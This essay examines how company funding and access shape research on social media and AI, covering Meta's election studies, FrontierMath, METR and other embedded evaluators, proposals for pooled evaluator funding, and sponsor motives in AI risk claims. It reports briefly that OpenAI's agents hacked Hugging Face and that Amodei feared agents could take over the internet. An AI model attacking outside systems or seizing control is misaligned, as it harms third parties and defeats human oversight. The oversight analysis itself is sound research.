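Technology companies have an advantage that tobacco companies lacked, because researchers often need a platform's own data to find out what it shows its users. Tobacco researchers could buy cigarettes and recruit smokers without the industry's help. Meta took almost two years to deliver the data it had promised to Social Science One, an academic partnership. Researchers had already published several papers when they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. There is no sign that the omission was deliberate, but the researchers had no other data to check against. X told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.

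A company can also shape a study by changing its product while the study is running. Meta worked with academics on experiments during the 2020 US election. It had to approve the experimental designs, and an independent observer described the arrangement as "independence by permission". According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the academics working with Meta didn't disclose when they first published. Meta may have had good reasons for these measures during an election, but the experiments then tested a platform with less harmful content than usual.

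AI researchers face similar limits when they study how people use chatbots, because the companies hold the records. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on interviews with experts in AI safety and ethics, treats industry involvement as both a problem and an opportunity for this reason. Researchers can study other questions without special help from a company. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports spending about $70 from a Swiss public grant on access to the models it tested. Researchers depend most on companies when they need private data or enough computing power to train a large model.

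The drug industry is a closer comparison for AI than the tobacco industry, because medicines help many people and harm some, and their makers hold much of the data. The funding effect is much smaller for drugs than for reviews of passive smoking, but it may be larger in AI ethics than in drug research, because someone writing a commentary on AI has far more room for judgement than someone reporting a drug trial.

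### Ties that readers can't see

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period covered by each journal's disclosure rules. At least one author had such a tie in 49% of the articles, but readers could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20%. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had an author with such a tie.

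The 49% includes articles whose authors had ties to companies other than funding for the article. Past collaboration was the most common tie, so an author who had written an unrelated paper with a Microsoft employee two years earlier would count. Some authors may have sincerely thought such a tie didn't matter. The search also missed a lot of funding. When the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which the editors had received company money.

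Company ties were concentrated among the most prominent researchers. Only 21% of authors had a tie, but almost all of those with six or more articles in these journals did. About a third of the academic editors also had ties, and none of the articles they handled disclosed those ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that 80% of the articles had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie. They assumed that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the few who agreed to be named. Other researchers can't check who was classified as having ties, because the team withheld its data to avoid identifying individuals.

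A paper's ties to a company are easier to spot when company employees are among its authors. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field behind chatbots. It found an industry-affiliated author on 28% of the papers and on more than a third of those from 2024. But the field's main association, the ACL, doesn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest, so a company grant to a university author may stay hidden.

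Better disclosure would not be difficult. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* includes a checklist covering grants, free computing power or model access, past jobs at AI companies, shares in them and relatives who work for them. Researchers would need this information to compare papers by funder.

### Citations and topics

Company-funded AI papers tend to be cited more than others. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, using the funding that authors had acknowledged. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Companies had funded about 10% of the papers. In their longer series, the company-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

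Company money may not have caused the extra citations. Companies may choose researchers who are already successful, and they publish software that many later papers have to cite. Citation counts also don't measure whether a paper favours the company that paid for it.

Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. This result is weaker than it looks because the threshold for high impact differed between the two groups. The percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group's h-index is the largest number h for which h of its papers have at least h citations each. Company-funded papers therefore needed at least 570 citations to count as high-impact, while papers with other funding needed at least 893.

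They also call company-funded research insular because it cites other company-funded papers more than average, by about 2 percentage points. By the same measure, though, papers with other funding and papers with no funding were even more insular. Company-funded papers did cite newer work, but only by about three months on average.

The choice of topics is better evidence of influence. Among the social media articles, company ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms' structure and dynamics affect what happens on them. This pattern would suit a company that wanted to blame its users instead of its product, as when Coca-Cola funded research that emphasised exercise over sugar. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether the companies changed researchers' interests or supported researchers who were already interested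 in these topics.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies and six universities. They searched titles and abstracts for risks that matter once people use a system, such as medical errors, misinformation and addictive design. These topics appeared in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The difference is modest, although the paper accuses companies of severe neglect.

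Relative to their total output, companies published about a third as much as universities on misinformation but twice as much on accuracy, including false statements by chatbots. Chatbots that make false statements are hard to sell, so companies have a commercial reason to work on accuracy. However, the comparison sorts papers by where their authors work, and some of the university authors probably had company grants. Companies may also study misinformation without publishing the results.

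### Timnit Gebru and the funding of critics

A company has the most control over researchers it employs. While working at Google, Timnit Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Google fired her after she refused to retract it. Google said she had resigned and that the paper didn't meet its standards for publication. The paper appeared in 2021.

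On either account, Google reviewed its researchers' criticism of a technology it was developing, and objected. Abdalla and Abdalla also cite leaked documents, first reported by Reuters, in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". Together these are good evidence that a company can pressure in-house critics, but not of how often this happens, because outsiders don't hear about papers that researchers quietly abandon.

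The case is less relevant to university research, because a professor who loses a company grant usually keeps their job. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest that companies may vet university grants in a similar way, but offer no direct evidence.

Defenders of company funding can also point out that companies support some of their critics. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, and some of his funding came from an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry. Two of the researchers who reported undisclosed ties in social media research belong to a university centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft. Company ties therefore don't always prevent people from criticising the industry.

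Funding a few critics doesn't show that a company is even-handed. Suppose a field has 100 researchers whose work suits a company and 100 whose work doesn't. If the company funds 80 from the first group and 20 from the second, it can truthfully name 20 critics it supports while shifting the field in its favour. Judging whether a company is even-handed requires comparing the conclusions of the researchers it funds with those of the researchers it doesn't.

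Companies may also fund critics of their rivals. When the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit, criticised Google's payments to academics in 2017, Google objected that the group's funders included Oracle, which stood to gain from hurting Google. Critics make the same argument about research funded by Google.

### A study that would compare conclusions

Researchers could adapt the methods of the drug reviews to find out whether company money affects what AI researchers conclude:

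1. Choose a question on which a company clearly prefers one answer, such as whether its recommendation algorithm increases political polarisation, and register the methods in advance.
2. Collect every study of that question, including preprints and company reports.
3. Remove the names of authors, funders and companies, then have two people rate whether each study's results and conclusions suit the company.
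4. Have other people record the authors' grants, jobs, data access and computing credits, using CVs as well as the papers.
5. Compare the share of favourable conclusions with and without company ties, among studies of similar design and date.

If half of the independent studies were favourable and the risk ratio matched Cochrane's 1.34 for conclusions, researchers would need about 130 studies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 295 social media articles split almost evenly by company ties, so they would be enough if they all addressed one question. But they cover five topics, with 31 to 82 articles each, so researchers would probably have to combine several questions, as Cochrane combined many drugs.

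Recording how each study tested its results would also help. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that a 2010 paper by Meta researchers used a lenient 10% threshold for statistical significance when measuring benefits to well-being. The 2020 election study found 2.6% fewer votes for Trump among people who left the platform, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. The correction was good practice, and standards had tightened over the decade, so these two studies are poor evidence of a double standard. A larger comparison could show whether researchers with company ties consistently apply stricter tests to harms than to benefits.

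Researchers could run a stronger test by comparing studies of a Google product that were funded by Google, by its competitors and by public agencies, much as Oostrom compared the same drugs under different sponsors. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, to separate the influence of money from the selection of sympathetic academics. Researchers' work could also be compared before and after they receive a grant. Ideally, the comparison would be between people who narrowly won a grant and people who narrowly missed out, but only the companies know who the runners-up were.

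Even a careful comparison of published work would miss studies that companies did not publish. For example, Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several hate groups. The bans followed a surge in hate speech during the 2020 protests, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on failed interventions against hate speech, and outsiders can't tell how many interventions the company tried. They propose requiring companies to disclose which experiments they run, even if the results stay private. This would give researchers something like the FDA's list of antidepressant trials.

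## AI companies and the researchers who test their models

Outsiders can't test an unreleased AI model or study a platform's private data unless the company gives them access. The company can therefore influence their research even if it doesn't pay them, but its influence may be strong at one stage and absent at another.

### Meta's election studies

Michael Wagner, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the appointed observer of Meta's 2020 election experiments and published his assessment in *Science* in 2023. The outside academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the papers' text, and Wagner considered the results trustworthy. But he described the earlier stages as "independence by permission" because Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew what the company could measure, while the academics could ask only for studies they knew to be possible. He did not think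 later collaborations should copy the arrangement.

The researchers had independence over publication, but not over the choice of questions or access to data. One observer's judgement can't show whether any result was biased, but readers who had only the papers would have known much less about how the two sides divided the work.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research non-profit Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for measuring what AI models can do. OpenAI had paid for it, but their agreement kept Epoch from saying so until OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems didn't know who was paying. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2%.

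OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch also admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors about the funding.

As a safeguard, Epoch did not give OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems, so that it could compare a model's score on those problems with its score on the rest. A comparison this small can detect only large differences. If a model could solve a quarter of the problems without having seen the solutions, its score on 50 of them would usually fall between 13% and 37% by chance alone. The comparison would therefore expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but not one with a modest advantage.

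In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems, so the lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. By publishing the score, Epoch showed that it was willing to report a result that was awkward for its funder. But Epoch had compromised its independence earlier, when it accepted terms that hid OpenAI's funding and gave OpenAI the answers.

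### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, *Wired* reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, and that people close to the team thought the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. OpenAI replied that the team's analysis was rigorous and covered disruption as well as benefits. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them.

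If the former employees are right, the team lacked independence both in choosing its questions and in publishing its results, as can happen to central bank economists who study their own bank's policies. But much of the account comes from unnamed sources, and a company can also drop a paper because it is weak. A list of the projects the team had started and why each one ended would be much better evidence than either side's description.

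### METR's money and ties

Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test an AI company's models or safety practices. One of the most prominent is the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). METR's *Featured Research* says the organisation accepts no compensation for this work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them.

Free use is still a benefit that a company can withdraw. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that this benefit and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It shares a research centre with some of their employees, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with company staff. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, but experts with no ties at all would be hard to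 find in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers.

Losing access to AI models is a bigger risk for METR than losing money. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, though the commitments may cover several years. With that funding, an offended AI company couldn't easily put METR out of business, but it could still refuse to give METR access to its next model.

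METR does publish unfavorable findings about AI companies. In February 2026, Anthropic issued a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this part of the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, questions and framing. METR hasn't lost its access to Anthropic over the criticism. One case can't show whether METR holds back elsewhere, but it is better evidence of METR's independence than a policy statement.

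### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records, and the researchers published their report in August. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

The researchers at first had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was far too much material to read in that time, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they wrote in their report had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother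 Jones is not neutral, because its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the most damaging of these details came from the researchers themselves.

A shortage of time tends to favour the company, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose the records contain evidence of ten failures, each in a different file, and the reviewers can read a third of the files. If they choose the files at random, they will find about three failures and miss about seven, so even an honest report can make the company look better than it should.

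Evaluators also often have little time to test a model before its release. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days. It got four, after already cutting back its plans. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

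### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge and spoke of "employee-like access".

Anthropic started with the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly. It said there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and the work was urgent. Accenture also has an agreement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and NPR found no mention of this possible conflict in the two firms' press releases. Accenture probably doesn't need the evaluation fees to survive, but a harsh report could damage the rest of its relationship with Anthropic.

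METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, gives the evaluator much more protection. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026), they can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

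Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have these rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level system with only METR at the top. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. That would let Anthropic choose which reviews are published, although a public list of reviews in progress would at least let readers see which ones never appeared.

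Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirements much better than Accenture does. The operational requirement is harder to meet for evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices on its laptops.

### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators learn a lot from the company's staff, so staff must feel free to talk to them. In early October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack.

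Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI fired them over their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the inquiry. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he was told verbally that he was being dismissed for how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to safety organisations, and denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

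OpenAI disputes this. It says it dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns, and that an investigation confirmed the three had mishandled sensitive information. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who sympathises with the researchers, reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the investigation's findings.

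Whichever account is true, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, especially if they aren't sure what the rules allow. Balesni says former colleagues told him they were afraid to speak, though he has an interest in the dispute. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect the company's secrets and the employees. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment.

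Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, but the terms gave METR less than it had proposed.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Each has different terms.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks, starting in December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions.

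The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. If that model behaves worse than the released ones, the public report will be more reassuring than the full findings. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers can't keep the results to themselves, but the public must rely on the committee to act.

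Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal. The right is valuable, but readers still won't know what the missing evidence was.

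METR will study OpenAI's largest training run of its kind to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting because it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Transluce says its access isn't "employee-like". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's terms require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI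 replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The arrangements with published terms compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who chose the outsiders | Who paid | Who controlled access | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's election studies | Meta chose two lead academics, who chose the rest | Meta paid for the research but not the academics | Meta | The academics |
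| FrontierMath | OpenAI commissioned Epoch | OpenAI | OpenAI had most of the answers | Epoch, but it had to keep the funding secret at first |
| Hugging Face inquiry | OpenAI | METR took nothing from OpenAI | OpenAI | The researchers |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | Anthropic, at roughly employee level | METR, with limited redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individuals | Transluce, except for computing | OpenAI | Transluce, on released models, with redactions |

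The outside evaluators usually controlled the text, and in the later cases they also refused the company's money. But the company chose them every time, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back, or hired by a rival company, has some reason to seem easy to work with, even if it doesn't charge for its work.

### Pooled money and random assignment

Anthropic says that funding for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) had already proposed a common fund. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million a year. Even the lower figure is close to the total METR raised in 2024.

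An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would select and pay the evaluators, replace them after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie point to Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from consulting for the company and overlooked signs of fraud.

Their plan doesn't assign evaluators at random, unlike the successful experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. If five organisations are qualified to test a model and one is lenient, a company that can choose will pick the lenient one every time. If the fund draws lots, the company will get it only 20% of the time, and leniency will no longer bring in extra work. A fund that selected evaluators on merit could also avoid the lenient one, but only if it knew which one that was, and the companies that pay into the fund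 might lobby over the choice.

Random assignment needs enough qualified evaluators to choose from. The field has a few dozen organisations, and far fewer can test for a specialised danger such as help with biological weapons. If only one can do the job, random assignment achieves nothing. The fund could still pay a second team to repeat a random sample of the first team's tests. This would be much easier than repeating a drug trial, because the company can keep an exact copy of the model.

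### The laws and the White House accord

In late September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and CNBC notes that nobody has settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access they should have or whom they should report to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says these agreements support its commitments under the accord. A company can apparently choose its own evaluators and still claim to comply.

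California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that month. One creates a framework for "independent verification organisations", and the other sets up a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, also provides for such organisations. Fathom, a non-profit that helped draft the bill, wants the government to license these organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue could otherwise start "rubber-stamping" their work.

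A licence that the government can revoke gives an evaluator some reason to be honest, but may not be enough. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, but false reports were still common. In the European Union, a code of practice under the AI Act describes when companies should seek independent assessments, but signing it is voluntary.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a non-profit, wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, because the companies now hold all the bargaining power. Such a law would address evaluators' access to the models, which pooled funding alone can't do.

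Only some of these safeguards have measured support from other fields:

| Safeguard | Measured effect in drug trials, pollution audits or experiments on advice |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the company assigns the evaluator | Less false reporting in Gujarat, as part of a package |
| A fixed fee from a common pool | Part of the same package, with no separate evidence |
| A second team repeats some of the tests | Part of the same package, with suggestive evidence of its own |
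| A public list of tests before they start | Mixed results from trial registers |
| Disclosure of terms and conflicts | Changes readers' opinions, but mixed results on whether it improves advice |
| A right to publish without consent | None |
| Evaluators who work inside the company | None |

A right to publish may be useful despite the lack of measurements, since companies have used contracts to suppress findings. A common fund is practical, since the Health Effects Institute has run on one for decades.

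Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors that regulators keep permanently inside the largest banks. Those inspectors work for an authority that the banks can't dismiss. The six METR employees at Anthropic are there because the company invited them, and no law would stop it from withdrawing the invitation.

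## Judging AI risk research when the sponsor's preferred conclusion is unclear

A drug company wants its drug to work, so readers know to distrust results that favor the drug. People disagree about what an AI company wants them to believe about AI's dangers. Some critics think that frightening claims help AI companies win customers and hold back competitors, while others think these claims cost the companies money. Readers who misjudge what the company wants will discount the wrong studies.

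### Two accounts of what the companies want

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. Anyone can download and run an open-source model, so its developer can't monitor how people use it. A law that made developers prevent misuse would therefore be much harder on companies that give their models away than on companies that sell access.

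Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to serve an industry's interests. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that he wanted AI to stay open-source. Meta was giving its main models away at the time, so his employer stood to lose from rules that restricted open-source AI.

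In September 2026, after AI executives called for slower progress, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites economist George Stigler's theory in response, which holds that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A company may welcome costly rules if they cost its rivals more.

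Alarm may also work as advertising, since buyers may assume that AI capable of wiping out humanity is also capable of doing their work. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's sales pitch and helps spread it. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, links the idea to the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that Meta promotes its advertising to investors as a "mind-control ray". Critics who warn that Meta controls people's minds are repeating that pitch, and they can do so sincerely, without being paid by the company or plotting with it.

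The opposing view is that alarm about AI hurts the companies that build it. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that frightening people about your own product would be an "incredibly dumb" scheme. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that a serious incident at any AI company could hurt Anthropic's business by leading to public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its model may also have to delay the release and lose sales.

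Evidence that warnings about AI risk hurt the AI industry doesn't show that they hurt the company giving them. Fortune (2026) describes a critic who accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, an accusation the company called "complete and utter nonsense". The same critic complained that Amodei's warnings were making business difficult for AI companies. Both complaints could be true. Suppose a company has 30% of a $100 billion market. If its warnings lead to rules that shrink the market to $80 billion but drive out enough rivals to raise its share to 40%, its sales rise from $30 billion to $32 billion.

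### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the internet.

The essay appeared in September, two months before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, called "existential risk" Anthropic's marketing department. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei was very worried, but not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf argues that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself because a company's moral concerns and its self-interest don't align, even if Amodei is sincere.

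The more Anthropic stands to lose from Amodei's proposals, the more strongly his essay suggests that he is sincere. The company committed itself only to admitting outside evaluators. Slowing down would depend on other companies joining in, and Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, Anthropic would give up little, so the proposal is weak evidence of his sincerity.

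*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay. The release broke no promise, because Amodei hadn't offered to slow down alone. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

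Anthropic's prospectus is a better test of the idea that alarm attracts investors. If the company believed this, it should have stressed the danger to potential shareholders. The public version spent 93 of its 335 pages on risks and mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but US companies have to disclose risks to investors and can be sued for leaving one out. After a close reading, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and what it would give up for safety. This is one blogger's judgement, but it is consistent with Anthropic expecting alarm to put investors off.

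The share sale doesn't settle the question. Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that they closed 17% higher on the first day. The warnings didn't scare investors away, but they may not have attracted them either. In the weeks before the sale, investors had cut their estimates of the company's value by more than a third after a briefing on its finances and a fall in technology shares, so they seem to have been paying attention to ordinary financial news.

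### Differences between companies

AI companies with similar products have lobbied for different policies. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download. Anthropic didn't sign, although its CEO, Dario Amodei, said he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

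A reader can't tell what a company wants from the government just by looking at what it sells. Anthropic sells access to models that people can't download, so regulatory capture could explain why it didn't sign, but OpenAI and Google also make money that way and they signed.

The executives' past statements are some evidence of sincerity. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post, written before OpenAI existed, in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei says that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Neither man invented the danger to sell his current products. Their statements are weaker evidence that their companies' research is unbiased, because investors may have preferred founders whose beliefs suited the business, much as a drug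 company can fund researchers whose methods suit its drug.

### Claims about AI, a model and its safeguards

A company's interest also depends on what the claim is about:

| Subject of the claim | Why a company might sound alarmed | Why it might sound reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | To attract attention, or rules that burden rivals more | To avoid a backlash, or rules that burden everyone |
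| Its own model | To show that the model is powerful | To avoid delays, lawsuits and nervous customers |
| Its own safeguards | To protect itself from later claims that it hid a problem | To satisfy customers, investors and regulators |

The sponsor's preferred conclusion is clearest in research on safeguards. Almost every AI company wants people to believe that its safeguards work, so a company's report that they do deserves the same caution as a drug company's report that its drug works.

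Claims about a company's own model are harder to judge. Anthropic said that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious security flaws in software. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman compared this to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million. His joke describes a company claiming both that its model is dangerous and that it can protect its customers. It is unclear whether the company gains when people believe the first claim, but it obviously wants customers to believe the second.

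TelecomLive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* reports that LeCun, who had left Meta by then, blamed the alarm over Mythos on "self-delusion", which would make it an honest mistake instead of a sales strategy. He was responding to a claim by Aisle, an AI security company, that smaller and cheaper models could do much of the same analysis. If Aisle is right, Mythos is less special than Anthropic suggested, but AI in general may be more dangerous, because many more people can use the cheaper models.

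### How much an unclear motive weakens a report

Suppose an honest study is right 80% of the time, whether the model it examines is high-risk or low-risk. A finding of high risk is then four times as likely for a high-risk model as for a low-risk one (80% versus 20%), so it multiplies the odds of high risk by 4. A reader who started with even odds would end up 80% confident that the model is high-risk.

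Now suppose the sponsor can reverse 30% of the results it doesn't want. If it prefers a finding of high risk, the share of low-risk models reported as high-risk rises from 20% to 44%, because the sponsor reverses 30% of the 80% that would have been reported as low-risk. For high-risk models, the share reported as high-risk rises only from 80% to 86%. A report of high risk now multiplies the odds that a model is high-risk by 86/44, or about 1.95.

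Suppose the sponsor prefers a finding of low risk and reverses 30% of "high" findings, whether they are right or wrong. The share of studies that report high risk then falls from 80% to 56% when the risk is high, and from 20% to 14% when it is low. A "high" report is still four times as likely when the risk is high. It is as strong as evidence as it was before, because this sponsor never changes a "low" finding to "high".

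A reader who thinks the sponsor is equally likely to want either answer should average the shares before dividing them:

| What the sponsor wants | High-risk models reported as high | Low-risk models reported as high | A "high" report multiplies the odds by | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| "High" | 86% | 44% | 1.95 | 66% |
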